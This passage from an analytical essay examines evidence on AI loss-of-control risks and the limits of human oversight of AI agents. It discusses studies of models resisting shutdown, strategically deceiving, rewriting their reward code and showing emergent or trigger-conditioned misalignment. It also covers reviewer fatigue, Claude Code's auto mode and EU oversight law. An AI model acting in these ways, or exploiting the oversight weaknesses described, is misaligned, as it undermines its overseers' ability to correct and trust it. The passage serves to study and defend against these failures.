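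### How good the evidence on loss of control is

The review by Uuk and colleagues shows how these problems limit what experiments can say about the gravest harms. Three of its authors independently rated each study on three kinds of validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. One of the studies, which tested whether 16 models would resist being shut down, illustrates what they looked for:

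- **Construct validity** is whether a study measures what it claims to measure. Some models reasoned about the good of their organisation, so they may have been solving the problem in front of them and not trying to preserve themselves.
- **Content validity** is whether it covers the whole of the property. The study tested sudden crises, but a system could also protect itself slowly, by hiding its abilities or gathering resources.
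- **External validity** is whether the result would hold elsewhere. The scenarios left a model no way to keep its goal except a harmful one, and real situations usually offer more choices.

Uuk and colleagues marked each study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" for each kind of validity. A single "insufficient" made its evidence "speculative". If most marks were "proceed with caution", the property was rated "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were "reasonable", it was rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The 19 studies produced 25 ratings because some covered more than one property. Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property.

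| Property | Ratings | Judgement | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting with little direction | 3 | Weakly plausible | Mostly coding and other technical tasks |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | The two studies disagree |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a goal that matches the intended one only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour may be inconsistent, not goal-directed |
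| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Controlled conditions and few kinds of persuasion |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how training measures success | 2 | Weakly plausible | Artificial training or prompts |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Staged crises |
| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Memorised questions can look like self-knowledge |
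| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Many scenarios pushed the model towards deception |

None of the 25 ratings gave a study a "reasonable" mark for external validity. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to improve on this for the most dangerous properties. Nobody should release an AI agent on the internet to find out whether it can copy itself to other people's computers and stay there. Strong evidence is therefore lacking partly because safe experiments are limited, and regulators who wait for it before acting might never get it.

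The overall verdict of "weakly plausible" could describe a danger with a one in ten chance or a one in ten thousand chance, because it is not a probability. The verdict also depends on how strict the raters are. Harsher marks would leave only strategic deception as weakly plausible, with six of the other properties speculative and situational awareness highly implausible. More generous marks would make agency and strategic deception highly plausible. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, so their sample may make the dangers look better supported than they are.

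The bigger limitation is that the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its best-rated study found that models failed tests of situational awareness. A year and a half later, a model raised the possibility of a test in nearly every case. Recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness, but the review's one negative finding is already a poor guide to current models. A regulator who had relied on that finding as a reason to trust later test results would have made a mistake.

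One of the reward-hacking studies shows why even weak evidence can matter. Researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. In a new environment, the models then sometimes rewrote the code that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to do so. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behavior. A rate that low is easy to miss in a small test but could still cause many incidents in a widely used product.

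### A side effect of narrow training

The only goal-misgeneralisation study in the review reported a side effect that surprised the researchers who found it. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly.

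Besides learning to write insecure code, the model showed "emergent misalignment", harmful or hostile tendencies across many subjects. Betley and co-authors wrote that a mature science of alignment "would be able to predict such phenomena in advance", implying that the current science could not. A developer listing the likely side effects before this training would probably have named little besides insecure code.

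Later research found the same effect outside code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it with wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each. Wrong advice caused about as much misalignment in each field as in the others, and more than insecure code did, though this may be due to how the researchers generated the advice. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are also the ones developers are most likely to leave in their training data by accident. According to the paper, the misalignment arises because the training strengthens "persona features", which are patterns inside the model that correspond to a type of character.

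Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training. From these they could predict, to some extent, how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. They also found that the training changed the activations for the training and test questions in fairly similar ways, which may help explain why the effect spreads. But they did not find a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well and clearly reduced the misalignment.

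The effect can be hard to detect even when a developer knows about it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can hide it until something in the conversation triggers it. For GPT-4o, the triggers included contexts that resembled the original training, such as a template for writing code. A note about a Python programmer was a weaker trigger. A developer that tried a remedy and then asked only ordinary questions could conclude that the problem had gone, even though customers using the model to write software could still trigger it.

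Developers are aware of this danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among other limitations, that some misalignment may appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find than the company expects, and that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The company still considers severe misalignment across all contexts very unlikely in the models it assessed. It may be right, but its confidence rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is less useful if models can change suddenly from one to the next.

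Emergent misalignment was at first a case of ignorance, because nobody had listed it as a risk. Only after someone found it by accident did research turn it into an uncertainty that developers can describe, test for and, in some experiments, partly predict.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Another way to judge foresight is to look at old predictions. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

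Many people concluded that the fears were exaggerated. Seven years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, though nobody has systematic data on how common or severe it is. People also use AI to manipulate opinion, but not yet widely. OpenAI broadly predicted the right kinds of harm but expected them too soon. The staged release may itself have prevented some misuse, so the lack of obvious harm in 2019 does not entirely count against the forecast.

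Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, because a benchmark score on a given date is a definite number. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people to predict long-term risks and related shorter-term events. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

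Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had expected on three benchmarks testing mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. Superforecasters underestimated progress most. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI outcomes that happened, while experts had assigned 24.6%.

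A few benchmark questions about one fast-moving period are a small sample, and forecasters who guessed too low on one were likely to guess too low on the others. The results still matter for control, because a government that had planned its safety rules around these forecasts would have acted late. They are much weaker evidence about the gravest risks. The median expert in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups were equally accurate on questions about the next three years, but that cannot show which group's extinction estimate is closer to the truth.

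Effects on people are harder to forecast than benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Scoring forecasts would not catch this failure of foresight, because hardly anyone had thought to ask about these effects.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to decide what to do before these questions are settled, a problem that *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier rules would have prevented.

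Some governments acted early by requiring extra safety measures for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, since more training generally meant more ability. Developers then found that they could also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers. A model trained below the threshold can now have abilities that the rules were meant to cover.

The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, in which evidence comes too late to be of much use. In the evidence dilemma, however, researchers may never get conclusive evidence, because by the time they have studied one generation of models, people are using the next. This weakens the case for waiting for more evidence.

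Governments can reduce the dilemma by choosing early measures that produce evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Uuk and colleagues similarly treat weak evidence as a reason to look for better evidence, not to dismiss the danger. But such measures do not protect anyone directly, and a government that only collects evidence about a catastrophic risk is still delaying protection against it. How much more it should do depends partly on what can be foreseen about the harm.

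### What people can and cannot foresee

People can foresee many kinds of harm without knowing how often they will happen. Examples include fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons and agents that go beyond their instructions, all of which people described years before models were good enough to cause them. Developers can test for the skills involved, but how much harm follows depends on who wants to cause it, what else they need and how well others defend themselves. The case of GPT-2 suggests that such forecasts can correctly identify a danger but be wrong by years about when it will arrive.

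For other harms, people can predict the frequency but not the form. A hospital that has checked a few thousand summaries can estimate that about one in a hundred will contain a serious mistake, without knowing which patient it will affect or what the mistake will be. Similarly, red teams have jailbroken every system in the British tests, so the next system will very probably have a weakness too, even if nobody can say what it is. Such estimates are good enough for deciding how many checks to make or how much insurance to buy. They hold only while the model and its uses stay roughly the same, so a developer has to redo them after each update.

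Some harms cannot be foreseen in either way. Before 2025, nobody could have estimated the rate of emergent misalignment, because nobody had thought of it. The same was largely true of the errors made by chatbots trained to sound warm, and it may be true of how years of talking to AI companions will affect people who start as children. Premise 3 is strongest for these harms and weaker for misuse and ordinary mistakes, where developers often know enough to take precautions but may not take them. More testing can uncover some unknown harms before release, especially if developers look hardest at new training methods and unfamiliar uses, but they will discover others only afterward.

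## Can a human reviewer catch and stop errors?

If some harms become apparent only after release, somebody has to notice them while people are using the system. Organisations usually give this job to a person who monitors what the system does and can correct, override or stop it. Lawmakers call this human oversight and rely on it heavily. Makers of AI agents also rely on it, and their products often ask users to approve one action after another.

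### What a reviewer can add

Suppose the housing office's model drafts a warning to a tenant who is two months behind with her rent. The official who reviews it remembers that the office's payment website broke down in March and that this tenant phoned about it. Nobody wrote that down, so the model could not have used it. The official has the authority to hold the letter back. If she lets it go out, the tenant can still ring the official, explain what happened and ask her to withdraw it. A software filter could catch many wrong deadlines, but it would have no record of the phone call, and the tenant could not ask it to reconsider.

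*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes similar hopes in the research literature. People may be better than machines at applying ethical considerations and social norms, and at judging unusual cases. In some studies, operators did find errors that automated systems made. But the official can help the tenant only if she reads the draft properly, doubts it and feels free to refuse it.

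### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. The provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
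- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this rule for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

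The European Commission's *Article 26* also places duties on deployers, who must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think that the system endangers people even when staff follow the instructions.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by White & Case, explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The duties were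 delayed partly because the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow.

Even then, Article 14 will not cover every use of a general-purpose model, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Confiding in an AI companion or asking a chatbot to write a program is normally not on the list of high-risk uses. The same chatbot could also be used to rank job applicants, and lawyers have disagreed about who decides its purpose in that case. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool like ChatGPT does, since the user chooses what to do with it.

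The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more of the burden on the provider. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything in its instructions, terms and advertising, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A provider that clearly excludes recruitment in all of these materials can stay outside Article 14. An employer that then uses the chatbot to rank applicants may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose. An employer that does not realise this is unlikely to have arranged any oversight.

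Companies cannot take a system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category just by adding a human reviewer. According to the summary of the draft guidelines in SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a reviewer changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which people use it. The guidelines will not be binding, so the courts may read the Act differently.

The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in automated decisions. It said the reviewer should have enough knowledge and independence to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes this passage and adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. Crick is a scientific adviser to the British government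 but wrote in a personal capacity.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues tried to say exactly when a reviewer is effective. They start from the aim of reducing risk, which is also the aim of Article 14, and argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions. She must be able to make a difference (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be in charge of her own actions (self-control) and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). In the housing office, each condition could fail in an ordinary way:

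| Condition | What the official needs | How she could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to stop or change a letter | The system sends each draft after two minutes unless she objects |
| Epistemic access | The real deadline, and the knowledge that models invent dates | She sees the draft before the file, and its date sticks in her mind |
| Self-control | The ability to keep her attention on the task | She reads 200 nearly perfect drafts a day |
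| Fitting intentions | A wish to protect tenants from errors | She has to write a report every time she refuses a draft |

The last row shows how a well-intended requirement can backfire. Making reviewers explain their decisions may make them more careful, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also discourage them from overriding the system. For example, if an official has to file a report on every refusal but not on approvals, approving is less work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and theories of what makes work satisfying, suggests that people may be more likely to want to do the job well if it is motivating and satisfying.

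Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible. This connects effectiveness with the tracing condition of meaningful human control. An official who could not have known about a false deadline, or could not have stopped the letter, does not prevent the harm and does not deserve blame for it. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some evidence that people feel this themselves. In its experiment on oversight, which involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The result does not show how many crashes they could have prevented.

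Of these conditions, Article 14 best covers causal power and knowledge. For self-control, it mainly requires that reviewers can "remain aware" of automation bias, which may not help much when they have already reviewed some 200 drafts that day. It does not mention reviewers' intentions. The deployer's duty to support its overseers could fill part of this gap if regulators interpret it to include reasonable workloads and the freedom to refuse.

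Sterz and colleagues chose not to specify how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions program need different kinds of oversight. Their account helps an organisation see why its oversight might fail, but the organisation itself has to measure how often that happens.

### What happened when researchers tested reviewers

Doubts about human oversight predate today's generative AI. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. In Crick's summary of his findings, the policies often assumed that people could do things that, according to the evidence, they could not do reliably. Green also worried that oversight might make a flawed system look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show that people could oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

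Human reviewers sometimes accept bad advice from an AI because they trust it too much, and sometimes reject good advice because they trust themselves too much. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and co-authors covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but somewhat worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

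Those experiments used older systems, but the pattern has become more important as models have improved. If a model drafts letters better than the official does, her corrections may introduce more errors than they remove. Her review may still be worthwhile if she is good at catching the few errors that would make tenants lose their homes, because an average score gives those errors the same weight as any other.

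A reviewer may also share the system's faults. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system made their choices less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. They could refuse the advice, but they either did not know it was discriminatory or did not intend to do anything about it.

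Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, used to ask its users by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

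Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. How the two sets of decisions overlapped is more revealing than the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had worked together, with either able to stop a command, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers did worse on the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, catching about 5% of those 116, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked.

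Adding reviewers would not easily solve this. If reviewers made their mistakes independently, two who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, and it would take about 15 to match the automatic check. In practice, they would probably miss many of the same commands, especially if each assumed somebody else was paying attention.

The 13.6% may not hold for every reviewer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and each had just one chance to catch one dangerous command. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so it does not show how often the testers or auto mode would have blocked those by mistake. And Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison, an early critic of security in coding agents, accepts the main point about tired reviewers. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026)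 wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about auto mode, and notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Data from real use suggest the same pattern. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

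Late in a session, the testers let through about 95% of the dangerous commands. In the off-switch game, an agent had no reason to wait for an administrator who approved everything. Waiting for a reviewer who lets through so many dangerous commands would prevent little harm.

### Are experienced users paying less attention?

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real use from late 2025 and early 2026, found that people move from the first approach to the second as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work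 between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users change how they supervise rather than supervising less. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt. Someone who has worked with an agent for months may be better at sensing when it is about to go wrong, so they can let it run and step in when needed. On this view, a law that required approval of every action would waste attention on harmless steps.

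The same figures could also reflect fatigue. The refusal rate in the later experiment fell as sessions went on, and users may turn off approvals because they are tired of them. Interruptions don't show that users are looking for danger, either. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interruptions, only 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

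The rate per turn can also mislead, because some turns contain more actions than others. Suppose a new user interrupts 5% of turns and an experienced user interrupts 9%, but the new user's turns contain ten actions each and the experienced user's contain 30. The experienced user would step in about once every 333 actions and the new user once every 200, even though the experienced user interrupts a larger share of turns. These action counts are invented, but the longest turns in Claude Code did grow. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while a typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

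Each reading is probably true of some users. The usage data are not enough to determine how common each is, because they measure how often users stepped in, not how many serious errors they missed. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked the agent will have given up long before their 750th session. Software is easy to supervise this way because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while an official who lets an agent send letters all morning has no such test.

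Customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models seemed to supervise hard tasks less. The company estimated that people were involved in 87% of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. It considers these estimates upper bounds because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Only about 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but at that rate an agent that takes thousands of actions a day could still do something irreversible many times a day.

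The option that experienced users were choosing has since become the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans began in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen otherwise. The product still goes back to asking the user if the automatic check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People will therefore review fewer actions, but harder and more dangerous ones.

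### How automation weakens the people who supervise it

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with having people supervise automated systems in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine gets, the less practice its operator has and the less she knows about what it was doing just before a failure, so she is less prepared to take over when it does fail.

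In the housing office, an official who used to write every letter knew the appeal rules by heart. After two years of approving the model's drafts, she may have to look the rules up. A colleague who joined last month has never worked out a deadline without the model and may not notice when it gives an impossible one.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make errors harder for a human reviewer to catch. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Earlier systems typically gave a reviewer one result to check, such as a risk score. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than anyone can read them, and its user has to judge them while doing her own work, so she looks for shortcuts. The paper cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed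 that code was correct if it passed its tests.

This combines two problems that need different evidence. One is fatigue, which can develop within an afternoon and may be cured by a break. The experiment with the 1,053 testers supports it directly. The other is loss of skill, which takes months or years. For this, Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of critical thinking, workers' accounts of their own decline, and early research that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That evidence makes it plausible that people who review agents lose skill, but does not yet show how much or how quickly.

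Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could shape the next model. Developers often use people's approval as a signal in training. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make the next reviewer even less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. An agent could even learn which failures people tend to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, and it would be weaker where developers check results in other ways, such as running the code.

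Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned which search results to trust. They argue that a search engine returns a page for its user to judge, while an agent acts and asks the user to authorise the action, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. People also learn from mistakes they find out about, and a reviewer who approves a false deadline may never find out it was false, so she could become more confident without getting better at catching errors.

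Others expect better training to make agents so reliable that nobody needs to watch them. If an agent made almost no serious errors, a weak reviewer would do little harm. But someone would have to verify that reliability, and the developer's own tests may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues add that training on people's preferences cannot simply replace oversight, since people often prefer agreeable, confident answers that make them less critical.

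### Giving reviewers a better chance

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, each to be carried out by either the developer or the organisation that uses the agent. Several would change what a reviewer sees and when. She could write down her own answer before seeing the agent's, so that it does not influence hers. The agent could finish a piece of work and then show her all the changes together, instead of interrupting her 50 times. Strict limits on what the agent may do alone would save her attention for decisions that need it.

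Figures from Claude Code give some support to asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most single actions were probably harmless, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger. But the high rejection rate for plans is evidently a sign that users read them.

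Other remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI so that reviewers keep their skills. Nobody who gains from a quick approval should be the one to give it. These measures take up time that organisations hoped to save by using agents. A housing office that had its officials write letters by hand one day a week would lose a fifth of the benefit, and its managers would need a good reason to accept that.

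Mitchell and colleagues suggest measuring how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors, which they call canaries, among the agent's real outputs. Suppose the office plants 20 false deadlines in a month's drafts and the official catches eight, or 40%. If she also finds 12 real false deadlines that month, there were probably about 30, and about 18 reached tenants. The office still doesn't know which letters were wrong, but it knows roughly how many. It can then check whether shorter shifts or a different screen would help reviewers catch more. The estimate is rough with only 20 planted errors, and it holds only if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. It also covers only the kinds of error that the office already knows about.

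Measuring reviewers also means monitoring them at work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use the results to judge reviewers' performance, and that reviewers who know about the planted errors may learn to look for little else. Most of the proposed remedies have some support from research on older kinds of automation, but a few are new, and nobody has yet tested the whole set on AI agents. Users may also resist them. In earlier research, people tended to dislike designs that made them rely less on the system.

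### From supervision to teaming

All these remedies treat the reviewer as a supervisor who watches a machine and corrects it. Andreas Tsamados, Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo argued in *Human control of AI systems* (2024) that this approach is wrong for systems built on general-purpose models, because their behaviour is too varied and unpredictable for one person to supervise from outside. Drawing on examples from defence and security, they proposed "human-machine teaming", in which control comes from people and systems working together and adjusting to each other.

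In the housing office, a supervisor would receive a finished letter and press "approve". If the official and the model worked as a team, the model might instead show her two possible deadlines it had found in the file, and she would choose the one that applied. She would then contribute to the decision where her knowledge was useful, and she would keep some of her skill by using it.

Agents already do a little of this. Anthropic's usage study found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. This suggests that it can detect some of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic cautions that it may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

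Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal way to divide the work. The system produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, this made joint decisions more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. The method suits questions with a fixed list of possible answers better than open-ended writing, and its guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set it up. Even then, at 95%, up to 50 sets in every 1,000 could leave out the correct answer, and no person would review those with only one answer.

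Teaming therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of catching errors. Instead of having to notice the machine's mistakes, as a supervisor would, a teammate relies on the machine to detect when it is uncertain, and it may make its worst errors with confidence. Shared work can also blur responsibility. If the official and the model settled on a deadline together, the office still needs to know who is responsible for it. The official can fairly be held responsible if she really made the choice, but not if she merely picked the answer the model had listed first.

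The official and the model can also both lack the information needed to catch an error. If the appeal rules changed last week and nobody has told the official or updated the model, the official may discuss the deadline carefully with the model and still get it wrong. The tenant is the person most likely to discover the mistake. Crick argues that oversight should include her as well as the official, which means telling her that AI played a part in the decision, giving her reasons she can dispute and offering her an effective way to challenge it. A second official who hears her appeal would have the advantage of starting with a reason to think the letter was wrong.

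## Can people still intervene after release?

A tenant who appeals can get one letter corrected. But if the model keeps inventing deadlines, someone also has to change it, limit it or stop using it, and the official who reviews the drafts may not have the power to do any of these. The companies that build and run the model hold most of that power, and regulators and courts hold some.

### Nine points of intervention

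The table lists the points where people can intervene in a generative AI system, from its training data to a court order. The first three come before release, but they recur with every update, so a developer can also use them to correct a product already in use.

| Point | Who can act | What they must know | How fast it works | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Which material would teach a harmful skill | Months, since it affects only later models | Anything an existing model has learned |
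| Training | Developer | Which behaviour to reward and how to measure it | Days or weeks for an update, months for a new model | What earlier versions did |
| Release decision | Developer, or a regulator with the legal power | How far to trust the tests | At once | A rival's release of a similar model |
| Access limits | Whoever runs the model | Which users or uses are dangerous | Minutes to days | What people did while they had access |
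| Deployer settings and permissions | Deployer, sometimes the user | What the task requires | Minutes | Actions the system has already taken |
| Monitoring | Developer, deployer, users, outside researchers | What would be a sign of trouble | Hours for obvious faults, years for slow harms | Any harm, since it only detects |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Whoever runs the model | Which earlier version was better | About a day for a large service | Decisions people made on the bad version's advice |
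| Withdrawal | Whoever runs the model | Whether users can manage without it | Hours to switch off, longer to replace | Copies and habits that people keep |
| Legal orders | Courts and regulators | Enough to prove a breach of the law | Usually months | Harm done before the order, or outside its territory |

Intervening at the early points can prevent more, but it requires more foresight. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data works only if the developer knows beforehand what to leave out. Correcting the data later also doesn't change models already in use. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) mentions accusations that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its chatbot Grok on images of child sexual abuse. If the accusations are true, deleting the images from the training data would not change the existing model.

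The later points need less foresight but depend on one another. Monitoring is useless if nobody can act on the results, and a rollback is possible only if someone has kept a better version. Chin and colleagues describe how each part of a control loop can fail. The signals may be distorted, too coarse or too late. The people in charge may be unable to decide, or may stick to a rigid rule. They may also intervene at the wrong moment or in the wrong place.

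The company that runs the model controls nearly all the ways to intervene quickly. A court can order that company to act and punish it if it refuses, but the court normally cannot shut the model off directly.

### What published weights take away

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it. The developer then cannot see what people do with their copies, block an abusive user, restore an earlier version or switch the model off. If the developer discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected model, but people who want the fault will keep the old one. They can also train their copies further to remove safeguards.

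Once a developer publishes a model for download, it can no longer limit access, monitor use, roll the model back or withdraw it. Those controls pass to whoever holds a copy, which is sometimes an advantage. The hospital whose supplier changed its summarising model without warning would have been safer with its own copy, because it could have kept the version it had tested. Outside scientists can also study a published model in ways that a company selling access might not allow. But someone who downloads a model to harm people will not monitor or restrict their own use.

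The law then has to deal with many services instead of one developer. On 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act began banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban covers "nudifiers", which undress people in photographs. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the same day the Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding such apps.

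*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online the day the ban began, and that most of the biggest could be reached from at least two EU countries. One day is too soon to judge the ban. Some pressure on such sites has worked before. By January 2026, the British regulator Ofcom had fined one for lacking proper age checks, and some high-risk sites had stopped serving British internet addresses after its enforcement action. But anyone with a suitable downloaded model can start another site, so authorities may have to keep closing them. App stores and search engines are useful to regulators because there are only a few of them.

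A developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are published. Developers therefore have reason to be surer of a model before publishing its weights than before offering it through a website. How much surer depends on what the model can do, since publishing a model with very limited abilities would do little harm.

### How OpenAI released and withdrew a flattering model

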